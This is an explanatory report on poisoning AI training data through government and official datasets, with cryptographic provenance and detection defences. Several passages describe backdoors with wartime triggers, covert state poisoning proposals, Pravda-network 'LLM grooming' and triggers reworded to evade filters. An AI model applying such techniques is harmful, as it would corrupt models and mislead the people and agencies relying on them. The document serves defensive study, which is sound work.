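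More years of data would not correct it. If the records hold N cases and A's share is s, the next year adds 50 cases, of which 50s are in A. The new share is

(Ns + 50s)/(N + 50) = s

After ten years, the records would contain 620 cases and A's share would still be 58.3%. If the agency had split its inspections equally, A's share would have fallen to 51.6%. A model that sent every inspection to the district with more recorded fraud would do even more damage, because B would never get another inspection.

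The agency can break this loop by counting cases per inspection. Inspectors found 29 cases in 583 inspections in one district and 21 in 417 in the other, which is about 5% in both. Choosing some inspections at random would also help. But these remedies require records of inspections that found nothing, and some agencies may keep only the cases they confirmed.

Feedback can cause errors without an attacker, and in private companies as well as public bodies. A bank that refuses loans to people in one neighbourhood, for example, will not learn whether they would have repaid. But public bodies have powers that make such errors more serious. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select childcare benefit claims for review, and in the scandal over those benefits it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. No attacker caused the scandal, but it shows how much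 harm an agency can do when it acts on false suspicions.

The consequences of poisoned data are more serious still in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. People working at that pace would have little time to question an error in the underlying data. This danger applies mainly to military and intelligence data, and much less to the statistics and guidance that civilian agencies publish.

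### Why a state might poison data

In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI systems to support military decisions. An attacker who corrupted the data such a system relies on might influence an enemy's decisions without destroying any equipment. Bresnick and Probasco also warn of serious consequences for civilian data.

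Some people in the military have openly argued for such attacks. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposes that the United States secretly poison the data behind rivals' military AI, under the law that governs covert action. Such an operation would require the president's approval and notice to Congress. Conti thinks that using someone inside the rival's laboratory or supply chain would be the most effective method, but also the hardest.

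Conti would limit the attacks to military systems, such as those that identify vehicles, and avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure. He accepts that rivals could respond in kind, and that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. The article gives Conti's own views and is not evidence that any government has carried out such an attack.

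Hershkovitz argues that states are suited to data poisoning because they can wait for results. A state could plant a backdoor whose trigger appears only in wartime, such as a pattern on its own military vehicles, and peacetime tests would probably miss it. States can also hire contractors or criminals to make an attack harder to trace. States could plausibly do this, but it does not follow that they would choose to do it through official data. If the aim is to influence chatbots, setting up new websites takes fewer resources than breaking into a statistics office.

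### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt by a state to influence chatbots used its own network of websites. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of pro-Russian sites that it called Portal Kombat, now better known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the network has more than 190 sites and, citing later investigations, that it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly republish material from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

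The volume led researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, to suspect that the sites were meant for chatbots rather than human readers. They called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

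*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study of chatbots in the UK and Switzerland, disputes this interpretation. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four instances each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in each country, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, and four of these used the link to support a falsehood.

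The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that reputable sources hardly covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots encountered "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, and used whatever their searches found. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

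The low overall figure deserves some caution. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both countries and accounted for about two-thirds of the 21 cases. The study covered only English prompts on one day in April 2025, and the researchers call it preliminary.

I think both explanations can be true. The researchers expected successful grooming to affect many kinds of questions, but an attacker who floods the web with false articles should do best where little reliable text contradicts them. We would therefore expect results concentrated in data voids with or without deliberate manipulation. An article in Lawfare likewise attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

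Neither test can show whether the articles influenced the models' training. The chatbots could search the web, so they may have found the false claims while answering. Hershkovitz goes further and writes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data". His evidence includes more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, 922 of them in the Russian edition. Those links are a plausible route into training data, but they don't show that any model learned a falsehood that way.

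Developers can also exclude a known network, as the TildeOpen team did, but excluding a national statistics office would be harder because they would lose its genuine figures too.

Other governments may be trying similar tactics. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", a bogus US think tank that a marketing company set up while working for Israel's government. The institute published over 100 reports without named authors in just over a week, apparently to sway search engines and AI assistants. This campaign also used a new site instead of existing official data.

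### When the state is the publisher

A government can influence models through its own publications without tampering with anyone else's data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24% for some search terms.

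Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who judged text by its web address might not recognise the source.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and described a "people's democracy".

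Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine people rated the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries with their own dominant language, the models' answers were also more favourable to governments that allowed less media freedom. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each finding could have a more innocent explanation.

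Government propaganda's influence on AI models is believed to have been unintentional so far, so it does not count as poisoning under a strict definition. It still matters for government data because a developer could confirm that an article came from the government and was unaltered, yet end up training a model on propaganda.

### Reasons to think official data is safer

Most official databases restrict who can change them. An outsider can post a comment on a news site in seconds, but has to steal a password or persuade an employee to edit a tax file. The methods that Graf and colleagues studied need no such access, and an attacker can automate them. The main exceptions to these restrictions are collections that publish submissions from the public.

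Statistical agencies check and revise their figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, revises its monthly job estimates twice and later adjusts them using records from employers' tax filings. A revision might remove a false figure from an early estimate, but a model trained on that estimate would keep the error. An attacker who knew the usual range could also choose false values that looked normal.

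Small datasets are easier to inspect, but they also take fewer false records to poison. At a minute per record, one person could read the 1,400 patient records in the warfarin experiment in about 23 hours. Reading the Common Pile's 2.7 million GovInfo documents at the same speed would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. In the warfarin experiment, however, about 40 false patient records were enough to change the predicted doses substantially, and a reader might not recognise them without the original medical files.

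These points make an attack on official data less likely to succeed, but they have little bearing on how much harm a successful attack would do. An attacker can plant text on the open web more easily, but that text usually doesn't enter a training corpus, unlike an altered record in a dataset that a developer already uses.

### Confirmed cases

None of the incidents involving government data described so far is a confirmed case of a poisoned model. The reported changes to US court dockets come closest, but nobody has publicly linked them to a poisoned model.

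Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of poisoning, none of which involved poisoned official data. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The Wikipedia and image-dataset attacks and the warfarin experiment were research demonstrations. The fourth case, the Pravda network, is real, but its effect on training is unproven. Tay is the only case in which attackers clearly changed the behaviour of a system in public use.

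No case of poisoning through government data has been confirmed, so there is no confirmed example to support the claim that it is already common. Attacks may still have gone undetected, because developers' secrecy and agencies' routine corrections could both hide them.

### A web page, a health dataset and a weather archive

The seven reasons are stronger for some datasets than for others. The table compares a British government page on how Universal Credit affects Child Benefit, the US file of vaccine side-effect reports, and the ERA5 weather archive. The ratings are my own judgments.

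| Reason | Benefits page | Vaccine reports | Weather archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | Strong, though web filters mostly judge text | Weak; the publisher warns of errors | Strong; a standard dataset for AI forecasting |
| No second source | Strong for details that few sites cover | Partial; medical records offer a check | Partial; other archives use many of the same observations |
| Public format and dates | Weak; outsiders cannot edit the page | Partial; a false report can copy the usual format | Weak; outsiders cannot edit the archive |
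| Many models | Strong, but one page is a tiny share of a crawl | Partial; mostly specialised models | Strong; several companies use it |
| Old systems, few staff | Unclear | Weak; an attacker need not break in | Weak; a well-equipped centre runs it |
| Important decisions and feedback | Partial; wrong advice can cost people money | Strong; publicity about a side effect can prompt more reports | Partial; forecasts matter, but new observations correct them |
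| State motive | Weak | Partial; states have spread falsehoods about rivals' vaccines | Partial; armed forces need forecasts |

The claim holds best for the vaccine reports. Outsiders can add records without breaking in, and a few reports can dominate the figures for a rarely used vaccine. News about a suspected side effect might lead people to report ordinary symptoms they would otherwise ignore, which would make the false signal more convincing. The publisher's warning helps only if developers heed it.

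A government web page that explains benefit rules is probably harder to poison than an ordinary web page, because an attacker would need access to the government's website. A successful change could do more harm, however, because a model would have few other sources for the correct rule, though people who use the page might notice the error before many crawlers had saved it.

The case for a greater threat is weaker for the ERA5 weather archive than the number of models trained on it suggests. By 2018, ERA5 was using about 24 million observations a day. Its software compares observations with a short forecast and rejects those that differ too much, so false readings from a few thermometers would have little effect. An employee or intruder who altered the finished files could do much more damage, because developers train models directly on those files, which are produced after the raw observations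 are checked.

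## Showing that data has not changed since it was published

A developer who downloads ERA5 or a table of flood claims usually cannot tell by looking whether someone has altered the file since its release. The developer could compare it with the publisher's original, but then the publisher would have to keep every original and send a trustworthy copy to everyone who asked. A cryptographic check is easier because the developer compares a few dozen bytes instead of whole files.

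### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in one flood claim gives a completely different one. To pass off a false table as the original, an attacker would have to find one with the same hash. Finding it by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

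If the disaster agency posts the hash of its table beside the download link, a developer who gets the table from a university's mirror can hash it and compare the result with the agency's. This catches damage during the download and tampering at the university. But an intruder who can edit the agency's website can replace both the table and the hash, and the two will match. BagIt, a format in which libraries package files with their hashes, has the same weakness. According to RFC Editor's *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, the format helps detect corruption but is not designed to withstand active attacks.

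A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The agency keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program combines the private key with the table's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the table. The intruder can compute a hash for the false table but cannot sign it without the private key. Developers need to get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Organisations called certificate authorities vouch for which key belongs to whom.

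A valid signature doesn't show that a table is the latest version, or the only signed version. A mirror could keep offering last year's table after the agency has corrected it, and the old signature would still be valid. Someone with access to the private key could also sign a false version and give it to only one developer.

An append-only log makes both tricks easier to notice. Whenever the agency releases or revises a table, it adds an entry with the table's name, the date and the hash. It also updates a running hash of the whole log:

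hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry and hₙ₋₁ is the running hash before it. If someone deletes or rewrites the fifth entry, h₅ and every later running hash change. Anyone who saved yesterday's value can detect the change by recomputing that value from today's log. If developers accept only tables that appear in the log, an attacker who has the key must also add the false version to the log, where everyone can see it.

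### Checking one row in a million

A single hash covers a whole file, so a developer who wants to check one row needs all the others too. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose the agency's table has a million flood claims. The agency hashes each row, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000 hashes. The next round leaves 250,000, and after 20 rounds only one remains, called the root. The agency signs the root.

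Suppose a developer has row 437,211, a claim for $10,000. To check it, the developer needs the hash of the row it was paired with, then the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree, one for each round. That makes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The developer hashes the row, joins the result to the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final hash equals the signed root, the row has not changed since the agency signed the table.

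If someone changes the $10,000 to $110,000 in transit, the row's hash changes, and so does every hash above it. The developer computes a different root and rejects the row. The encrypted connections that most websites use already detect this kind of tampering, but only until the file arrives.

A dishonest mirror operator can also alter the row and rebuild the whole tree, so that the false row and its 20 hashes are consistent with each other. But they produce a new root, which the agency never signed.

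The check doesn't detect a row altered at the agency before the table's first release, because the agency's software then builds the tree from the false figure and signs the root. If someone alters the row later, in a revised table, the log will show two different roots. Anyone with both versions can find the altered row in 20 steps by starting at the top of the two trees and following the branch where the hashes differ, but only the agency can explain why the row changed.

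| Where someone alters the row | Hash on the publisher's website | Publisher's signature | Signature and public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| On a mirror | Detects it, unless the developer takes the hash from the mirror too | Detects it | Detects it |
| On the publisher's website, without the signing key | Fails if the intruder also replaces the hash | Detects it | Detects it |
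| After release, with the signing key | Fails | Fails | Shows a new entry, if somebody looks |
| Before the first release | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The 20 hashes prove that a row belongs to the table, but not that the table is complete. A mirror could leave out the lowest claims, for example. A developer who trains on the whole table should therefore rebuild the tree and compare the root. That takes about two million hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds.

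The tree must also be designed to reveal added rows. *Verifiable official statistics* (Rusev, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a tree that fills the empty places in its bottom layer by repeating the last hash. A tree with 20 rounds of hashing has room for 1,048,576 rows, so a table of one million rows leaves 48,576 places empty. With this padding alone, an attacker could add up to 48,576 copies of the last row, almost 5% of the enlarged table, without changing the root. The researchers prevent this by including the number of hashed items in the final hash.

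Hashes also change when a file's formatting changes. If a program reorders a table's columns or changes the invisible characters at the ends of lines, every hash changes even though every figure is the same. Rusev and colleagues suggest putting tables into a standard form before hashing, with a fixed column order and fixed rules for quotation marks and line endings.

### Pages that change for good reasons

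Stored hashes work well against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web address that appears in a dataset's list and replaces the image there. The people who compile the list record each image's hash when they add its address. A developer then hashes each image after downloading it and discards any whose hash doesn't match the recorded one, so the model isn't trained on the replacement.

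The same check discards images that a website has only resized or compressed again. On government web pages, which are supposed to change, it can favour outdated information. When a benefit rate rises in April, the correct page no longer matches its stored hash, while an archived copy with last year's rate still does. A developer who requires the old hash will reject the correct page, but accepting any new version removes the protection that the check provides.

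Stored hashes also don't protect against a page that was already false when somebody hashed it. For example, if someone timed a false edit to enter a Wikipedia snapshot, the snapshot's hash would match the vandalised article and not the corrected one.

A ministry could handle legitimate changes by signing each new version of a page. The developer could then accept the April page because the ministry had signed it, without knowing its hash in advance. The signature would have to cover only the main text, since a rotating banner or visitor counter would otherwise invalidate it.

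### Content credentials and manifests

Content credentials apply this idea to images, video and other media. They are signed statements, usually stored inside the file, about who made the file and how it has been edited. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. Some newer cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10 from 2025, add content credentials to photographs.

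Public institutions are at an earlier stage. SFO Museum's *Asserting claims* (2026) describes tools that the museum, at San Francisco's airport, built to add credentials to its images, one at a time or in cloud storage. The museum tested them with sample certificates and with certificates it had signed itself. The tests showed that the software worked, but anyone can make a self-signed certificate in the museum's name, so outsiders could rely on the credentials only if the certificate came from an authority they already trusted.

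Content credentials suit satellite images and photographs better than tables, where a developer may want to check a single row. They also tend to get lost before training, because programs that shrink images or extract text from documents often discard them. Even if a credential survived, it would no longer match the changed content. The developer therefore has to check the original file and keep a separate record of the result.

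A training-data manifest signed by the developer can serve as that record. It lists every file in the training data with its source, download date and hash. If someone later alters a file inside the developer's company, the file's hash will no longer match the manifest, unless that person can also sign a new manifest. When the curation pipeline changes a file, the developer adds the new version and a note of the change, as the NSA guidance recommends.

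A manifest is also useful after an attack. Suppose the disaster agency discovers in June that its March table contained false claims. Developers with manifests can check whether they trained on that table by looking up its hash. The others would have to guess from the dates of their downloads, and a mirror might still have been serving the March table in May.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a manifest, or list of hashes, for the files in an AI model. The same method works for datasets. Most developers don't disclose what they train on, so it is hard to know how many sign manifests of their training data.

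### Who signs government data today

No large national data portal appears to routinely sign the datasets it lists. These portals mostly link to files hosted elsewhere, so signing them would mean vouching for data that the portals don't control. They could still record a hash for each file, which would at least reveal later changes.

Many statistical agencies exchange data in a format called SDMX, whose sponsors include the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. Rusev and colleagues point out that SDMX has no built-in cryptographic way to check where data came from or whether somebody has changed it.

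There are partial exceptions. The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs many of the PDF documents on GovInfo, but a developer who extracts their plain text for training loses the signatures. Bloomberg Law's *US Puts GDP Data on the Blockchain in Trump Crypto Push* (2025) reports that the US government began putting economic data on public blockchains on 28 August 2025. A blockchain is an append-only log copied across many computers, so no single organisation can quietly rewrite it. The Department of Commerce posted the hash of its latest report on gross domestic product (GDP) to nine blockchains.

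That hash covers one PDF file, so a developer who downloads the same figures through the government's programming interface cannot use it to check them. The hash also does not show that the figures are right. The department's announcement gives 3.3% as the growth rate "in July 2025", although the report covers the second quarter, which ended in June. A signature on that announcement would have been valid despite the mistake.

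Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department was making "America's economic truth immutable". President Trump had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier that month after calling its job figures "rigged", according to Global Government Forum's *US Department of Commerce starts posting GDP data on public blockchains*. The hash would have given little reassurance to people worried about political pressure on statistics, because it shows whether anyone has changed the report since August, not how the agency arrived at its numbers.

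Rusev and colleagues have built a prototype that covers the data itself. It hashes each series in an SDMX file separately, combines the hashes in a tree and puts the tree's root on a blockchain. It then adds the hashes and a signed statement of the publisher's identity to the file, so a user can check the data with only the file and one blockchain lookup. In tests, publishing typically took three to five seconds and checking took one or two. These times are encouraging, but they come from a test network, and an agency would still have to manage its keys and handle corrections for decades.

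### Signed copies of US federal data

The most useful signatures on US federal datasets come from outside the government. Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab's *Preserving public U.S. federal data* (2025) describes a project that downloads public datasets, signs the copies and shares them. Its archive of data.gov holds a package for each dataset, with the files, a record of the exchange with the server they came from, data.gov's description, a list of SHA-256 hashes, and the signatures. The lab says it gives the copy a new version number when it downloads a dataset again.

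Hardy explains in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance* that the hashes and signatures let users check that a copy is unchanged since Harvard made it, wherever they got it. This makes the archive safe to mirror. But if an intruder had altered a file on an agency's server before Harvard downloaded it, Harvard would have signed the altered file.

The lab gathered its first copies between 19 November 2024 and 6 February 2025, before most of the wording changes that Freilich and Kesselheim found in health datasets. Those copies can therefore serve as a baseline for checking numbers as well as words. The lab collected only files that data.gov links to directly, so the archive lacks data that data.gov links to only through an agency's web page.

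### Estonia's state registers

Estonia has used hashes to protect government records for longer and more widely than most countries. *Blockchains for Governmental Services*, an Oxford University working paper from about 2017, lists eight state systems that were adopting or using a hash-based service called KSI. They include the health, property, business and inheritance registries, the digital court system and the official gazette. Most of these records are unlikely to enter a public training corpus, but an agency that trained a model on them would need to know that they had not been altered.

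An agency sends KSI a hash of each record, never the record itself. Every second, KSI's servers combine the hashes they have received into a tree, add its root to a permanent "calendar", and send each agency the hashes that connect its record to the root, like the 20 hashes in the flood example. Guardtime, the Estonian company that runs KSI, says in its *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025) that it publishes a hash of the calendar in a newspaper every month. Even someone who took over every KSI server could not change the copies of that newspaper in libraries.

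The inheritance registry also links each record to the one before it, so deleting a record breaks the chain. Hashing records separately would reveal changes to a record but not its deletion.

e-Estonia's *KSI Blockchain*, a promotional page, claims that nobody, including the government, can "manipulate the data and get away with it". That goes too far. As the *Blockchains for Governmental Services* paper explains, the chance of detecting a change depends on how often somebody checks the records against their hashes. If an agency checks once a month, an intruder could alter a record the day after one check and restore it the day before the next. A model trained in between would learn the false figure, and the agency's next check would find nothing wrong.

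No one can reconstruct a record from its hash, so an agency that detects tampering still needs a backup. Estonia keeps backup copies of important registers in "data embassies", which are sites abroad under Estonian jurisdiction.

KSI lost its status as a "qualified" timestamping service under EU law on 12 June 2025. Courts presume that a qualified timestamp is accurate, so the loss may make a KSI timestamp harder to rely on in a legal dispute, but it doesn't affect the mathematics behind the timestamp. Guardtime continued to offer the service, and its disclosure statement doesn't include a reason for the loss.

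### False records, stolen keys and unwatched logs

A signature can show that data has not changed since it was signed, but not that the data was accurate. If the air monitors in Xi'an had signed their readings, the signatures would have proved that the low figures came from the monitors, but not that someone had stuffed gauze into the monitors. A signed copy of the net neutrality comments would still contain nearly 18 million fakes.

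A thief with the agency's private key could sign a false table that would pass every check. The agency may not learn of the theft quickly, since the credentials that a CISA contractor exposed were public for almost six months. Rusev and colleagues recommend keeping the most important keys in special hardware and requiring more than one person to approve their use, which also makes it harder for one dishonest employee or contractor to sign false data.

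A log limits the damage from a stolen signing key. The thief can sign new tables but can't insert them among last year's entries without changing the running hash. Once the agency knows when the key was stolen, developers can keep trusting the tables it logged before then. Developers can't reject the stolen key's signatures until they hear about the theft, and rejecting them doesn't undo training that has already finished.

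Corrections raise a similar problem. If an agency withdraws a table because of an error, the old signature remains valid and the old hash stays in the log, so a developer who checks only the signature could train on figures that the agency withdrew months ago. Rusev and colleagues propose adding a log entry that points to the correction and a public page where users can look up a dataset's status.

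None of these tools stops officials from changing data they have the authority to change. When the Department of Veterans Affairs relabelled its dataset on health care use, its website showed a new modification date but no new entry in the change log, according to PsyPost. An automatic log of hashes would have recorded the change. If employees had to sign their changes, the department could also have identified who made this one.

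Even then, someone outside the department would have had to read the log. The new modification date was already public, yet Freilich and Kesselheim had to compare hundreds of datasets with archived copies to find the pattern. Universities and developers could automate much of this work. Rusev and colleagues suggest that AI agents could compare new releases with the logged hashes and report any mismatch. An agent would detect a file that an intruder had replaced without signing it. If the publisher had signed the new version, the agent could only report the change, and a person would have to find out whether it was a correction, a policy decision or an attack.

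## Finding poisoned records before training

Someone has to examine the records themselves to find claims that were already false when the agency signed its flood table. Any method for doing this will miss some poisoned records and flag some clean ones. A method's detection rate is the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean records it flags.

### Rules and outliers

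The simplest method checks each record in a table against a list of rules and returns the records that break one. A rule for flood claims might require that the amount claimed doesn't exceed the insured value of the house, or that the claim's date falls within a recorded flood. Rules are easy to run, and anyone can see why a record failed, but they miss false values that could also appear in a genuine record.

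Rules can also flag a lot of clean data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes a test of Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns linked to security flaws. It raised 91 false alarms on 1,200 clean samples. When 240 of the 1,200 were poisoned, it found 149 of those 240. This was still the best result of any method tested.

Outlier detection scores each record by how far it lies from the others, and it needs no rules. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* calls it a first line of defence. A common version flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the values spread.

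Suppose the 20 genuine claims in the small flood district average $10,000, with a standard deviation of $5,000. A false claim of $110,000 is then 20 standard deviations from the mean. But the developer doesn't know which claims are genuine and has to calculate the mean and standard deviation from all 24. The four false claims raise the mean to about $26,670 and the standard deviation to about $37,500, so each of them is only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean and the test flags none. Statisticians call this masking. Measuring distances from the median, the middle value, avoids the problem here because four claims out of 24 barely move the median.

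Other versions handle records with many columns. An isolation forest repeatedly splits a table at random and counts the splits needed to separate each record from the rest. Unusual records need fewer splits. Deep k-NN, which *SAGE* (2026) describes, flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among the records most similar to it.

These detection methods all work best when poisoned records look unusual. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested several defences on malware data in which the poisoned files closely resembled normal ones. The attack succeeded on 92% of its targets without a defence, and its success rate stayed close to that with most combinations of malware detector and defence.

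Genuine records can look unusual too, and deleting them distorts a model much as capping them does. If the agency deleted two real claims of $60,000 each from its 200 claims, the average would fall from $10,000 to about $9,500.

A single ordinary-looking row can be enough to change a model's prediction for a chosen case. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) took cases that a model would later have to classify and added copies with the wrong label to tables of up to 2,400 rows. Across 30 public datasets, adding one mislabeled copy of a case reversed a random forest's correct prediction for that case 98.7% of the time, but logistic regression's only 1.8% of the time. The study focused mainly on two models that read the table when they make a prediction instead of training on it. One copy reversed their predictions 53% and 65% of the time, while their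 performance on other cases barely changed.

Comparing each new case with the stored rows found every exact copy, and flagged about 2% of cases when there was no attack. This check would miss a near-copy. It also works only after the targeted case arrives, because until then a single false copy usually matches no other row in the table.

### Earlier versions and other sources

Comparing a dataset with an earlier version shows every record that somebody has added, removed or changed. This would expose the swap of amounts between flood districts because eight rows would have new amounts, even though none of the values would be unusual. It can't expose a record that was already false in the earlier version.

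Most of the differences will be legitimate corrections. A developer can rank them by how unusual they are compared with the agency's past revisions. If the agency rarely corrects a claim by more than 10%, a change from $4,000 to $24,000 is worth calling the agency about.

Another method compares independent accounts of the same fact and flags any that conflict. For web data, the NSA suggests that a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. But the websites may not be independent. A hundred newspapers that print the same ministry press release amount to one source, and a network like Pravda can repeat a claim across its many sites. The method also can't check census tables and other series that have no second source.

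Some methods compare new data with a small set of records that somebody has verified as clean. *SAGE* cites a test of five such methods, whose performance collapsed when even less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. One method did worse than random guessing when a single image among 100 was poisoned. A developer should therefore check official records individually before using them as the verified set.

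### Spectral signatures

A model converts each text or image record into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. Similar records get similar numbers, so they can be compared even though they have no columns of figures. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, searches these representations for signs of poisoned records.

The developer takes all the records with one label and computes the average of their representations. After subtracting this average from each representation, the developer finds the direction in which the remaining differences are largest. Each record then gets the score

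sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is the representation of record i, r̄ is the average, and v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variation. The output is a ranking, and the developer removes the records with the highest scores.

This works if the poisoned records have something in common, such as a trigger, that shifts their representations the same way. If a fraction ε of the records is shifted by a distance d, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the records are satellite images labelled "forest". Clean images have a variance of 2 in the direction that separates summer from winter, and 1 in every other direction. With d = 10 and 5% of the images poisoned, the shift adds 4.75, so the direction of the shift has a variance of 5.75 and becomes v. Poisoned images then score about 90, and clean ones usually score close to 1.

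If only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, the shift adds 0.1 to the variance in the poison's direction, bringing it to 1.1. The direction v then separates the seasons, so the method removes images of unusually snowy or leafy forests.

A related method, activation clustering, splits the representations for each label into two groups and checks whether one looks suspicious. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two methods for medical images. The clustering step raised no false alarms in five training runs on clean chest X-rays, but on clean everyday photographs it raised them in two of five runs, at a rate of about 3%. The runs differed only in their random starting point, and the researchers could not explain the result.

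### Tracing a record's influence

Influence analysis starts with a suspicious prediction and ranks the training records by how much each contributed to it. The most direct way to measure a record's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and compare the predictions. In the flood model trained on 204 claims, four of them false, removing one false claim lowers the predicted average by $483, while removing a genuine claim of $10,000 raises it by about $10.

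Training a large model again for every record would be far too expensive. Researchers instead estimate the effect of removing a record, using the same curvature H as in the parameter-shift formula:

change in prediction ≈ (1/n) · pᵀH⁻¹g

Here n is the number of records, g is the slope of the loss on the removed record, and p is how much the prediction changes with each parameter. For a false flood claim, the estimate is −$481, close to the exact answer.

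Influence analysis requires a trained model, so a developer would have to use it on a trial version before the main training run. Somebody also has to notice a suspicious prediction, which is unlikely with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. A highly influential record is not necessarily false, since a real claim of $110,000 would have the same effect as a fake one.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of influence without training the final model. Its premise is that an attacker can make each poisoned record look normal, but the records must still push the model in the same direction. This may leave traces across the dataset, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated images. The filter combines six measurements of such traces in collections of images and text. Across 19 attacks, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones.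 The next best filter found 46.9% of the poisoned records and removed 23% of the clean ones.

The average does not show some of the filter's failures. In one attack, the filter removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often than before filtering. Against another attack, the filter missed the poison at every tested rate below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the records from datasets with no poison, and 20% when the dataset mixed several sources, as a collection from many agencies would.

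An attacker who knows how the filter works can also adapt. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary words can serve as triggers, so a search for strange tokens would find little. Li and colleagues' filter caught all the poison in this attack at first, but only about 13% after they varied its wording.

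The table shows the six methods applied to two ways an attacker could raise the small flood district's average. The first is to add four claims of $110,000. The second is to swap four of the district's $4,000 claims for $24,000 claims from other districts.

| Method | What it needs | Four added claims | Swapped amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A list of limits | Finds them if the limit is below $110,000 | Misses them |
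| Outlier detection | The table | Finds them if it uses medians | Misses them |
| Earlier version | A copy from before the attack | Finds four new rows | Finds eight changed rows |
| Independent source | For example, insurers' records | Shows that the average is wrong | Shows a smaller discrepancy |
| Spectral signatures | A model's representations | Finds them if they stand out together | Probably misses them |
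| Influence | A trained model and a suspicious prediction | Ranks them first | Ranks them no higher than genuine claims of $24,000 |

### Why rare poison is hard to find

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned records and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, which is better than most of the results above. If an attacker has planted 250 poisoned records, enough for the simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the detector finds about 237 of them.

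If a detector catches about 240 poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it will flag about a million clean records in a web corpus of 100 million, and only one alarm in 4,200 will be real. In a government dataset of 200,000 records with the same number of poisoned records caught, it will flag about 2,000 clean ones, and about one alarm in nine will be real. At a minute per record, one person could review the government dataset's alarms in a week but would need more than eight years to review those from the web corpus.

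The share of alarms that are real is

εd / (εd + (1 − ε)f)

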